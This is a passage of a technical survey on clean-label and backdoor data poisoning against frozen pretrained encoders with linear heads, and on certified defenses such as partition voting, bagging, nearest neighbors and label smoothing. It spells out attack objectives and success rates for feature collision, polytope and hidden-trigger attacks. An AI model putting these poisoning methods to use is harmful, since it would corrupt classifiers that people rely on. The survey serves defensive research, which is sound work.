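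Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They froze everything but the last layer and trained that layer on 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. They ran this test 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6 percent. Test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5 percent without poison. The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average.

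Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perfect success rate is not typical. Their head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it was certain to fit the poison. But having fewer images than features is not rare, since people often use linear probing because they have few labels, and the largest DINOv3 encoder outputs 4,096 features. The attack can also work with more images than features. When they added cats as a third class, which brought the clean training set to 2,700 images, it still worked on all 100 targets they tried.

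The attack was much harder against a network trained end to end. This experiment used a small version of AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10, starting from pretrained weights. A single poison failed because training changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back to those of its own class, while the boundary in the last layer hardly moved. Reaching a success rate of about 60 percent took some 50 poisons, each with the target image blended in at 30 percent opacity. The two experiments used different networks and datasets, so freezing does not account for the whole gap, but the movement of the features shows how fine-tuning undoes a collision.

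Seddik and Seddik found the reverse for backdoors, where feature learning made the attack easier. This is because the poisoned labels in a backdoor attack train the encoder to detect the trigger, whereas those in a feature collision train it to tell the poison and the target apart, which defeats the attack. Freezing the encoder prevents both kinds of learning, so it makes backdoors harder and collisions easier.

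### Surrounding the target

A collision in one encoder's feature space is usually not a collision in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore looked for a looser condition. Their convex polytope attack uses several poisons whose feature vectors surround the target's. Suppose the head gives every poison the label $\ell$. Then for every other class $i$ and every poison $z_j$,

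$$(w_\ell - w_i)\cdot z_j + b_\ell - b_i > 0 .$$

If the target's vector is a weighted average of the poisons' vectors, the expression's value at the target is the same weighted average of its values at the poisons. Those values are all positive, so the value at the target is positive too, and every linear head that fits the poisons also labels the target $\ell$. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target's vector is not such an average, some linear head labels all the poisons $\ell$ and the target something else.

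To attack an encoder they could not see, they made the poisons surround the target in many substitute encoders $g_i$ at once:

$$\min\ \sum_i \frac{\big\|g_i(x_t) - \sum_j c_{ij}\, g_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|g_i(x_t)\|^2},$$

where the weights $c_{ij}$ are nonnegative and sum to one for each encoder, and no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range. In their main test they altered five ship images in a training set of 500 so that the head would label one particular frog as a ship. They used 18 substitutes and eight victim encoders. None of the victims had the same weights as a substitute, and two had architectures that the substitutes did not include. The attack succeeded close to half the time or more on most of the victims, while feature collision against the same substitutes never exceeded half.

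Two features of the test helped the attacker. The substitutes had the same pretraining images as the victims, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately trained each head until it overfit the 500 images. The overfitting matters because the guarantee holds only for a head that fits the poisons, and a more strongly regularized head might not fit all five. Five points also span at most four dimensions, so in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions an unknown encoder will almost never place the target exactly inside the region. The attack therefore depends on the target landing close enough to it.

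Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the optimization stops as soon as the target enters the region, so the target tends to end up near the edge, where a slightly different encoder can push it out. They fixed the weights at $1/k$ for $k$ poisons, which puts the target at the center by requiring the average of the poisons' vectors to match the target's. This also removes the slowest step of the computation, cutting the time to make a set of poisons from 1,002 minutes to 47.

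With five poisons and a shorter run, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5 percent of the time across the eight victims, compared with 37.25 percent for the convex polytope. Its success rose to 57.75 percent with ten poisons and 75 percent with 25. Aghakhani and colleagues also extended the attack from a single photograph to an object by targeting the average features of five views of a car. The head then misclassified photographs of the car from other angles about half the time. This matters because an attacker seldom controls the exact picture that the classifier will see. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), found that mirroring the target image cut the success of feature collision to 7 percent.

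### The same conditions for every attack

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that published attack success rates depended heavily on each paper's experimental choices. For example, random crops and flips during training reduced the convex polytope attack's success rate from 88 to 19 percent. Stored feature vectors usually come from one unaltered copy of each image, so a developer who trains on them probably loses that protection.

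Their benchmark tests the attacks under the same conditions. They pretrained an encoder on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, froze it, and trained a linear head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker could use one ResNet-18 and change pixels by at most 8 steps out of 255. Aghakhani and colleagues later ran the same poisons against more encoders. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 trials. The last column is for networks trained from scratch on all of CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons.

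| Attack | Encoder known | Same architecture, other weights | Four other architectures | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 6 | 4–7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 4–8 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 10 | 6–9 | 2.3 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 6 | 3–14 | 2.7 |

In this benchmark, Bullseye Polytope was the only attack that worked reliably, and only against the exact encoder it was built for. Some of the successes against unknown encoders are probably ordinary mistakes, since a head trained on so few images gets many test images wrong even without poisoning.

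On TinyImageNet, which has larger images and more classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 100 percent of the time against a known encoder and 10.5 percent of the time against unknown ones. It also succeeded 44 percent of the time against a network trained from scratch, so training the whole network is not always a safe alternative.

### Filtering out collisions

Unlike backdoor poisons, poisons of this kind have to lie among images of another class in feature space. An image labeled "ship" that is built to collide with a frog must lie among frogs, and it stays there because the encoder is frozen. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes to exploit this weakness by comparing each training image with its $k$ nearest neighbors and deleting it if its label differs from the most common label among them.

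Aghakhani and colleagues tested this filter on their own attack. With five poisons among 500 images and $k=10$, it deleted about 26 images, including nearly all the poisons, and the attack's success rate fell from 42.5 percent to zero. With ten poisons, the filter needed a $k$ of about 22. The filter can fail when the poisons outnumber the real images of the target's class, because most of each poison's neighbors are then other poisons. It is also less effective when the target belongs to none of the classes. For photographs of flowers that the attacker wanted labeled "ship", the attack still succeeded 66 percent of the time at $k=50$.

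Removing the images farthest from the center of their class worked less well. Against 25 poisons, deleting 40 percent of the training data reduced attack success only from 75 to 70 percent.

None of these attacks was designed to evade a filter, but an attacker could try to evade one by adding poisons near the first ones to give them matching neighbors. Certified bounds limit what a given number of poisons can do, regardless of how the attacker made them.

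### Backdoors with a hidden trigger

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used feature collision to plant a backdoor without ever showing the trigger in the training data. The attacker pastes the trigger on an image $s$ from a source class, giving $T(s)$, and then alters an image $x_b$ of the class that the backdoor should produce:

$$\min_x\ \|g(x)-g(T(s))\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_b\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

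The poison looks like an ordinary, correctly labeled member of the target class, but its feature vector is close to that of a source image with the trigger. To make the backdoor work on new images and with the trigger in any position, the attacker optimizes many poisons together, repeatedly drawing new source images and trigger positions.

With a frozen encoder, this clean-label attack gives the linear head the same kind of training data as a dirty-label attack. The head receives only feature vectors and labels, and each poisoned image gives it a vector similar to that of a triggered source image, paired with the target label. BadNets would supply the same pairing, so the theory of the linear head applies without change.

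Saha and colleagues froze all of AlexNet except the last layer, which they trained to separate pairs of ImageNet classes, with 800 images per class and 100 poisons. The trigger was a colored patch covering less than 2 percent of the image. The attack reduced accuracy on patched source images from 98.7 to 43.7 percent, while accuracy on clean images was 98.2 percent. BadNets reduced accuracy on patched source images to 42.4 percent in a matching test. With 400 poisons, both attacks reduced it to about 22 percent.

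The attack was weaker on harder tasks. With 20 classes and a single source class, triggered images were classified as the target class 69 percent of the time. This fell to 31 percent when the trigger had to work on images of any class, compared with 5 percent by chance. With 1,000 classes and a single source class, the success rate was 36 percent with 400 poisoned images and 63 percent with 1,000.

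Training more of the network helped the defender. When Saha and colleagues matched features at an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images was 50 percent if they then trained only the last layer and 65 percent if they trained the last three. Spectral signatures, a detector that also did poorly for Zhang and colleagues, removed 135 images for each pair of classes. In eight pairs out of ten, it caught none of the 100 poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 15.

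The benchmark's low figure of 10 percent shows that these results depend on the conditions. The benchmark allowed only a small patch, with a quarter as many poisons and half the pixel change of the main AlexNet test. The network also matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the attack with a 69 percent success rate on AlexNet but only 18 percent on a ResNet-18. *Megatron* (2024) applies the same feature-matching objective to vision transformers, the architecture of most current encoders.

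### Lowering accuracy overall

An attacker may simply want to ruin the classifier. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks against a trustworthy frozen encoder. They assumed the attacker knows the encoder, the training data and the training procedure, and can add images but not change existing ones.

They start from gradient canceling. The attacker first chooses bad weights $\hat\phi$ for the head and then looks for poisons that make the gradient of the total training loss zero at $\hat\phi$, so that training does not move away from it. This condition is much stronger with a frozen encoder than when a whole deep network is trained, where a point with zero gradient may not be a minimum. The usual loss for a linear head is convex, so any such point is a global minimum, and training tends to end at the attacker's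 weights or at others that fit equally well.

They ran the attack in two settings. In the first, they pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without labels, then trained the head on the same images with labels. In the second, which they call transfer learning, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained the head on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 89.7 percent in the first setting and 93.0 percent in the second. The table shows how many points of accuracy the head lost when the attacker added 1,500 poisons, or 3 percent of the training set.

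| Attack | Same dataset | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient canceling, any pixel values | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient canceling, close to real images | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Feature matching, $\beta = 0.25$ | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, $\beta = 0.1$ | 12.44 | 33.45 |
| Feature matching, $\beta = 0.05$ | 14.37 | not reported |

Anyone who looks at the data could easily spot the unconstrained poisons. They resemble colored noise, and their pixel values are about 100 times larger than normal in the first setting and 290 times in the second. When Lu and colleagues required the poisons to have normal pixel values and resemble real images, most of the damage disappeared.

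Feature matching is their attempt to recover it. It splits the problem into three steps:

1. The attacker alters the weights of the clean head to raise its loss, which gives the bad weights $\hat\phi$.
2. The attacker applies gradient canceling to feature vectors instead of images. This is easy, and the resulting vectors would cut accuracy by 37 to 43 points if the attacker could insert them directly.
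3. For each poisoned vector $\zeta$, the attacker finds the training image whose own vector is nearest, keeps that image's label, and changes its pixels to bring its vector closer to $\zeta$. As in feature collision, a penalty with weight $\beta$ holds the pixels near the original.

The last step is the hard one because natural-looking images cannot produce every possible vector when passed through the encoder. A small $\beta$ lets the attacker get closer to the intended vectors but makes the poisons more visible. In the same-dataset setting, images made with $\beta=0.25$ stay within the normal pixel range. At 0.1 and 0.05, the pixel values are about 3 and 5.5 times too large, and a person can easily pick out the images.

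The transfer results are less alarming once the poisons with abnormally large pixel values are removed. With $\beta=0.1$, these made up 18 percent of the poisons, and when Lu and colleagues deleted them, the loss of accuracy fell from 33.45 points to 6.65. With $\beta=0.25$, it fell from 21.53 to 7.21. For a vision transformer that scored 98.9 percent on clean data, the loss after this cleaning was 6.33 points. A realistic attacker who can add 3 percent to the training data would therefore reduce accuracy by perhaps 6 or 7 points. That loss still matters, but a developer with a trusted test set could notice it.

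### Perturbing the whole training set

Unlearnable examples are an attack that lowers accuracy by slightly changing every training image. The changes correlate with the labels, so a network can reduce its loss by learning the added noise without learning to recognize the objects. The network then performs poorly on clean test images, which lack the noise.

Lu and colleagues tested one popular version of the attack on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the points of accuracy lost.

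| What the developer trained | ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, random starting weights | 74.84 | 75.53 |
| Whole network, pretrained starting weights | 26.43 | 29.04 |
| Linear head on the frozen encoder | 7.55 | 7.88 |

The first row uses no pretraining, so its columns differ only in the network. Pretrained weights removed most of the damage and freezing removed most of what was left, even though the attacker had computed the noise for the frozen encoder. The original argument for freezing holds here, because the attack works only if the network learns new features for faint noise, which a frozen encoder cannot do. Other methods for making unlearnable examples may work better, since this one chooses noise to make the training loss small and does not directly maximize test error.

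### When the defender trains a new encoder

The attacks above did best when the attacker had the developer's exact encoder or many substitutes pretrained on the same images. Huang and colleagues tested a harder case for the attacker. Their attacker had full knowledge of DBD, all the clean data, and the network's architecture, but could only train a similar encoder because DBD trains its own in-house. Huang and colleagues used the similar encoder to optimize a trigger as large as the whole image, so that triggered images would form a tight cluster far from the ordinary classes.

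Without a defense, the attack succeeded 99.70 percent of the time. Against DBD it succeeded 1.02 percent of the time, and clean accuracy was 93.21 percent. Ordinary errors spread evenly over the wrong classes would produce a success rate of about 0.75 percent. Huang and colleagues think the trigger failed because the defender's encoder started from different random weights and so learned different features.

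Bullseye Polytope fell from 85 to 10 percent on the same architecture with different weights, which supports that explanation. But the DBD test used the full defense, including filtering and fine-tuning, so it does not isolate the effect of the frozen encoder. The attacker also could have used their knowledge better. They optimized against only one substitute encoder, and they aimed for a separate cluster although a linear head needs only a separate direction. The CTRL attack, which chooses its frequency pattern without a substitute encoder, succeeded against self-supervised encoders trained from scratch on the poisoned images.

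### Keeping the choice of encoder secret

A developer who downloads an encoder could try to get the same protection by not revealing which one. In the benchmark, this looks effective against an attacker with only one substitute encoder. With 18 substitutes, Aghakhani and colleagues succeeded 42.5 percent of the time against encoders whose weights they had never used. The number of substitutes is probably the main reason for the difference. They also allowed larger pixel changes than the benchmark, but success was still 33 percent when they cut the limit to about the benchmark's level.

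Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell to between 20 and 25 percent when the attacker's substitute models and the victim models had no pretraining images in common. Keeping pretraining images private therefore gives a company some protection.

Keeping the choice of encoder secret protects a developer much less if the encoder is public. The developer most likely chose one of a limited number of popular models, and the attacker can download them all and use them as substitutes. The developer's encoder would then be among the substitutes, which would put the attacker in a better position than in any of the transfer tests above. Optimizing against many large encoders would take far more computing power than optimizing against the small networks in these experiments, but the attacker has to do it only once for each set of poisons.

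Keeping the choice of encoder secret also does not help against attacks that never needed the encoder, such as BadNets in Zhang and colleagues' tests. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor whose trigger comes from a fixed formula, without a substitute model or training data. Whether such a trigger works on a frozen encoder depends on how far it shifts the features, which secrecy does not affect.

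### Several encoders, or a more robust one

A developer could train a separate head on each of three encoders and take the majority vote. If an attack fools each head independently with probability $q$, it fools the majority with probability $3q^2(1-q)+q^3$. Voting would therefore lower the attack's success rate from 10 percent, the figure for Bullseye Polytope against other weights, to 2.8 percent. But it would raise the success rate from 85 percent, the figure for a known encoder, to 94 percent.

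Real heads are not independent. An attacker who knows all three encoders must fool them all with the same pixels, which is harder than fooling one, although Zhu and colleagues' method does this for 18 encoders at once. Even if the attacker doesn't know the encoders, the heads may share weaknesses, because encoders pretrained on similar images tend to respond to similar changes. The developer also has to run three encoders for every prediction, which cancels some of the savings in computation that made linear probing attractive.

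The more direct remedy is an encoder whose features change little when the pixels change little. If no permitted pixel change can move a feature vector by more than $\delta$, then a poison made from the base image $x_b$ stays at least

$$\|g(x_t)-g(x_b)\| - \delta$$

away from the target. When $\delta$ is small compared with the distances between classes, the attacker can no longer make a dog's vector coincide with a fish's without visibly altering the photograph. The same limit applies to hidden-trigger backdoors and to the last step of feature matching.

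The usual way to get such an encoder is adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for small pixel changes that fool the network and trains on the results. This makes pretraining take more compute and typically lowers clean accuracy, and anyone who downloads an encoder has to rely on the provider to have done it. It also protects only against changes of the size used in training. A yellow square on a stop sign is a large change to a few pixels, so an encoder whose output barely changes under faint noise can still represent the square clearly enough for a poisoned head to use it.

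## Certified bounds for heads on fixed features

A prediction's certified poisoning size is the number of training examples that an attacker could change without changing the prediction. An ordinary linear probe has no useful guarantee of this kind. In Shafahi and colleagues' tests, one poisoned image among 1,801 flipped the target's classification every time. Most certified methods take a vote among many classifiers and limit how many of them each poisoned example can affect.

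### Voting among separate heads

The simplest method comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). The developer splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains one classifier on each part, and takes a vote. Suppose the classifiers are 100 heads on a frozen encoder, and 90 of them vote "stop" for a photograph, 7 vote "speed limit" and 3 vote for other signs. An attacker who adds or removes one example changes one part of the data, and therefore one head. At worst, that head switches its vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which cuts the lead of 83 by two. After 41 such changes, "stop" still wins by 49 votes to 48, but a 42nd could reverse the result.

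In general, if the winning class has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up has $n_b$, the prediction survives

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, with one vote subtracted from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie. Altering an image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and may affect two heads. The guarantee in the example therefore covers only 20 altered images.

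The developer can use this guarantee without having seen the clean data. If the lead is 83 on the suspect data, every dataset within 41 changes of it gives the same prediction. These datasets include the original clean one if the attacker made no more than 41 changes.

The proof fails if one example can influence several heads. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image to a part using a number computed from that image alone, such as the sum of its pixel values. If the developer cut a list of images into consecutive blocks, one image inserted at the top would push others across every boundary. Training must also produce the same classifier from the same data, so they sort each part and fix the random seeds. Reproducible training is easier for a linear head with a ridge penalty, because its best weights are unique.

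Shared preprocessing can break the proof without anyone noticing. If the developer rescales the features by their average over the whole training set, one poisoned image slightly changes the input to every head. Training the encoder on the suspect images, as in DBD, breaks the proof for the same reason. If that training uses no labels, the proof still holds, but only when the attacker can change just the labels.

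The certified size can't exceed half the number of heads, so certifying a prediction against 100 changes takes at least 200 heads. On CIFAR-10, each head would then have 250 training images, too few to train a good network from scratch. Levine and Feizi did not use a pretrained encoder, and could certify half of the test images against only nine added or removed examples. When the attacker could change only labels, each of their networks could also learn from all the images without labels, and they could certify half of the test images against more than 300 label changes.

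*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general rule behind this trade-off. If a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to $N/n$. With the most data-efficient learner, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the vote by using each example to train several classifiers in a controlled way. A pretrained encoder instead lowers $n$, because the head only has to separate classes that the features already distinguish.

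### Bagging

Bagging trains each classifier on a random subsample of $k$ examples, drawn with replacement from all $n$. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved how much poison it tolerates. If the attacker alters $r$ examples, a subsample avoids all of them with probability $(1-r/n)^k$. At worst, every classifier whose subsample contains a poisoned example moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up. Let $\gamma$ be the winner's lead as a share of all votes. The prediction survives as long as

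$$2\left[1-\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^k\right] < \gamma, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r < n\left[1-\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)^{1/k}\right].$$

With 5,000 training examples, subsamples of 50 and a lead of 0.9, the prediction is certified to stay the same with up to 59 altered examples, even though about 45 percent of the heads would then have trained on poison. With subsamples of 500 and the same lead, the limit falls to five. But if the heads learn too little from small subsamples, the lead shrinks, and at a lead of 0.2 the limit for subsamples of 50 is only ten.

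There are too many subsamples to train a classifier on each. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 classifiers and used their votes to estimate a range for the true lead, so the certificates hold with 99.9 percent confidence instead of certainty. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger number without assuming something about how the classifiers learn. Linear heads are a narrow class, so a proof designed for them might certify more.

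Jia and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certified size of at least a given number. On CIFAR-10, features from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised certified accuracy substantially.

### How much a good encoder adds

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) measured this benefit in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* by comparing bagged linear probes on CLIP features with bagged classifiers that used no pretraining. They used STL-10, whose labeled training set has 5,000 photographs in ten classes.

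| Classifiers in the ensemble | Clean accuracy | Average certified size | Share of the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models on pixels | 35.2% | 1.3 | 0.03% |
| Networks trained from scratch | 55.9% | 2.8 | 0.06% |
| Linear probes on CLIP features | 97.9% | 68.8 | 1.4% |

These sizes come from the paper's introduction. Its detailed results give 3.7, 5.0 and 70.3 instead, which leaves the comparison much the same.

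Under the bagging formula, even a unanimous vote can't certify an average of 68.8 altered examples out of 5,000 unless each head is trained on a subsample of fewer than 50 images, or about five per class. With five examples of each, a linear head on CLIP features can learn to distinguish ships from trucks, but a network trained from random weights cannot.

STL-10 is a favorable test because it consists of ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles, and CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. On medical or microscope images, where frozen features are often much less accurate, each head would need more examples and the certified size would shrink. The comparison also measures the value of pretraining as a whole, since none of the three ensembles fine-tunes CLIP.

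A certified share of 1.4 percent would cover some of the attacks described earlier, such as those in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, where the attacker poisoned 1 percent of the head's training data. It would not cover the dirty-label attacks of Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 2.5 percent, or the attacks of Huang and colleagues, who poisoned 5 percent. The 1.4 percent is also an average, so some predictions are certified against less poisoning. An attacker who can choose the target will choose an input on which the heads' vote is nearly tied.

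Liu and colleagues found similar benefits for nearest-neighbor classifiers, which have their own certificate. Pretrained encoders also strengthened guarantees against manipulated test inputs and improved the accuracy of differentially private classifiers, which limit how much can be learned about any one training example.

### Frozen or fine-tuned members

The bagging proof allows any training method, so a developer could fully fine-tune a copy of the encoder on each subsample. The certified size depends only on the subsample size and the lead, so fine-tuning can increase it only by making the classifiers agree more. On STL-10 they can't agree much more, because the linear probes are already almost always right. Fine-tuning a large network on 40 or 50 images could also make it less accurate. Fine-tuning is more likely to help on tasks where the frozen features are poor.

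The difference in compute is very large, for example with an ensemble of 1,000 classifiers, each trained on 40 images for 25 epochs, and an 86-million-parameter encoder that outputs 768 features.

| | Linear heads | Fully fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder computation for training, in forward passes | 5,000 | About 3 million |
| Storage for the ensemble's members | 31 megabytes | 344 gigabytes |
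| Encoder passes per prediction | 1 | 1,000 |

The fine-tuned copies process a million images in total, each taking about as much compute as three forward passes, while the heads share one set of stored features. Freezing the encoder therefore makes an ensemble of this size practical for a developer who wants a certificate.

### What a certificate says about a backdoor

A certificate applies to one input. One issued for a photograph of a stop sign does not cover a photograph of the same sign with a yellow square on it. To certify a prediction against a backdoor, the developer has to count the votes for the triggered photograph. The developer can do this without knowing the trigger, by counting the votes for every photograph that arrives.

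The certificate then shows that the poisoned examples did not determine the prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. If heads trained on clean data would already mistake the stickered sign for a speed limit sign, the guarantee covers that wrong prediction. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore says that voting protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

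This assumption made little difference in Liu and colleagues' tests. With CLIP features, the average certified size was 69.9 for backdoors and 70.3 for poisoning without a trigger, so the trigger alone can hardly have changed the votes. A trigger that moves features further could reduce the winning class's lead before the attacker poisons anything.

All of these guarantees also assume a clean encoder. Every head uses the same encoder, so if it contains a backdoor, one trigger can change all the votes at once, even if the training set contains no poisoned examples. The certified size would still be 68.8, because it covers only poisoned training examples and not a backdoor in the encoder.

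### Nearest neighbors

A nearest-neighbor classifier has no head to train. It finds the $k$ training examples whose feature vectors lie closest to the input's and takes a vote of their labels. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, noticed that this old method comes with a certificate. At worst, one poisoned example pushes a correctly labeled neighbor off the list and takes its place, which cuts the lead by two. If the top two classes have $s_a$ and $s_b$ votes and ties go against the winner, the prediction survives

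$$\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

changed examples.

Here each voter is a single training example instead of a trained classifier, so using thousands of voters takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues used 5,000 neighbors, which is also the number of training images in each class. If all 5,000 had the right label, the prediction would stay the same after 2,499 changes, or 5 percent of the dataset. In practice the neighbors' labels are more mixed, to a degree that depends on the encoder. With 500 poisoned examples, CLIP features raised certified accuracy by 43.0 percent (presumably percentage points) over a standard hand-designed description of edges. Jia and colleagues kept pretrained features out of their main tests because someone might have poisoned the pretrained model.

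Such a large $k$ works only when every class has thousands of examples. A class with 100 training images can't win a vote among 5,000 neighbors, even if its images are the 100 closest. Reducing $k$ helps rare classes but also lowers the largest possible certificate.

Jia and colleagues also certified groups of predictions together, using a variant in which every neighbor within a fixed distance votes. An attacker with three poisons may be able to flip either of two predictions but not both, because the poisons that would flip one don't help flip the other. Certifying each prediction separately treats both as vulnerable. For 1,000 poisons on MNIST, joint certification raised certified accuracy by 15.1 percent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, did the same for bagging by computing the largest number of predictions that a single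 poisoned dataset can change.

### Adding random noise to the labels

If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can get a certificate from a single linear classifier and a calculation. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) start from an imaginary ensemble of infinitely many heads. Each head is trained on a copy of the data in which each label has been flipped at random with probability $q$, and the ensemble predicts by majority vote. An attacker who changes a few labels barely affects the vote, because the random flips hide most of the difference.

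Let $p$ be the majority's share of the vote in a two-class problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the prediction survives $r$ label changes if

$$r \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

The guarantee is hard to obtain because $p$ must be extremely close to 1. With $q = 0.0001$, a guarantee against 23 changes requires the minority's share, $1-p$, to be below $10^{-184}$, which is too small to establish by training heads and counting votes.

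A frozen encoder makes it possible to calculate a bound on $p$ directly. Code the labels as 0 and 1, and let $X$ be the matrix of training features. For a head trained by least squares with a ridge penalty $\lambda$, the output for a new input with feature vector $z$ is

$$\alpha^\top y, \qquad \alpha = X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}z,$$

where $y$ is the vector of labels. The output is a weighted sum of the labels, and the head predicts class 1 when the sum reaches one half. The weights $\alpha$ depend on the features but not on the labels. When the labels are random, the output is therefore a weighted sum of independent coin flips, and a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that it lands on the wrong side of one half:

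$$\Pr\left[\alpha^\top y \le \tfrac12\right] \le \min_{t>0}\ e^{t/2}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\alpha_i y_i}\right].$$

The developer solves this small minimization for each test input without training the imaginary heads. Under full fine-tuning, the features would also depend on the labels, so the output would no longer be a simple sum.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the method on 1,800 images of dogs and fish, with features from a ResNet-50 that they had pretrained on ImageNet without those animals. They also attacked an ordinary linear head on a frozen network, targeting each test prediction separately, and could flip more than 99 percent of them by changing at most 23 labels, or 1.3 percent, for each. Their smoothed classifier was provably correct on 81.3 percent of test images after any 23 label changes. On CIFAR-10, with SimCLR features, it was provably correct on half of the test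 images after any 175 label changes, or 0.35 percent of the training set. These guarantees cover the worst possible choice of labels, and random labeling errors would do much less harm.

The method also gives a limited guarantee against dirty-label backdoors, although Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test this. Suppose an attacker adds a yellow square to 20 stop signs and relabels them. If the certificate for a test image with the square covers 20 label changes, the classifier makes the same prediction it would have made if those 20 signs had been labeled correctly. Training on correctly labeled images with the square should teach the head to ignore it. But the published backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10 used over a thousand poisoned images, far more than 175.

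Clean-label attacks are harder to cover because the proof holds $X$ fixed, while changing an image's features changes $X$ and therefore the weights $\alpha$ for all the other examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that changing an image until its features no longer match its label is equivalent to changing the label, but changing only the label leaves $X$ and those weights the same.

Smoothing replaces the usual classifier with one that can be less accurate. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, the smoothed classifier was 94.5 percent accurate, compared with 99.1 percent for the undefended network. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) instead leaves the linear classifier unchanged and estimates how many training labels would have to change to flip its prediction for a particular person, such as a loan applicant.

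### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends certificates to other kinds of attack and training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers an attacker who watches a model learn from a stream of data and adapts the poison accordingly. It computes guarantees for simple models on features from a pretrained ResNet-18, reduced to the 30 directions in which they vary most, and on text features from the language model BERT. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) certifies robustness to backdoors using a family of measures that includes the one on which Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula is based.

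*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) follows the training procedure step by step, without a vote, and tracks the range of parameter values that any permitted poison could produce. In one test, the developer pretrains a model on three classes of retinal scans and then fine-tunes it to recognize a fourth, rarer one, in batches of 6,000. The guaranteed accuracy falls to that of the model before fine-tuning once the attacker can mislabel about 600 examples per batch, or 20 percent of those in the rare class.

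The same test gives a much weaker guarantee against triggers. Even with no poison in the training data, certified accuracy falls below 50 percent when the attacker can change the test image by 0.009, although the pretraining method was meant to make the model resist small changes. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so real attacks may do less damage.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) provides direct evidence of that gap by applying partition voting to language models. With 20 models in the vote, no certificate can cover more than ten changed examples. Yet when an attacker manipulated 10 percent of the training data, three versions of the attack succeeded 9.1, 35.7 and 24.3 percent of the time against a single model at a low sampling temperature, and at most 1.6 percent of the time against the ensemble. An ensemble with a small certified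 size can therefore still protect well against the attacks that people actually use, though an attacker who designed the poison to split the vote might do better.

The certificates closest to linear probing are for few-shot classification, where the developer has perhaps ten labeled images per class. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) replaces the linear head with a comparison of distances between CLIP or DINOv2 features. For each class, the classifier measures the distance from the test image's feature vector to that of each labeled image in the class, discards the few largest and few smallest distances, and averages the rest. It predicts the class with the smallest average.

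Suppose each class has ten images and the classifier discards the three smallest and three largest distances, then averages the other four. An attacker who alters two images can raise this average at most to that of the original sixth to ninth smallest distances, by making two small distances enormous. The attacker can similarly lower the average by making two large distances tiny. The prediction is safe if the right class would still be closest after the worst such shifts in every class.

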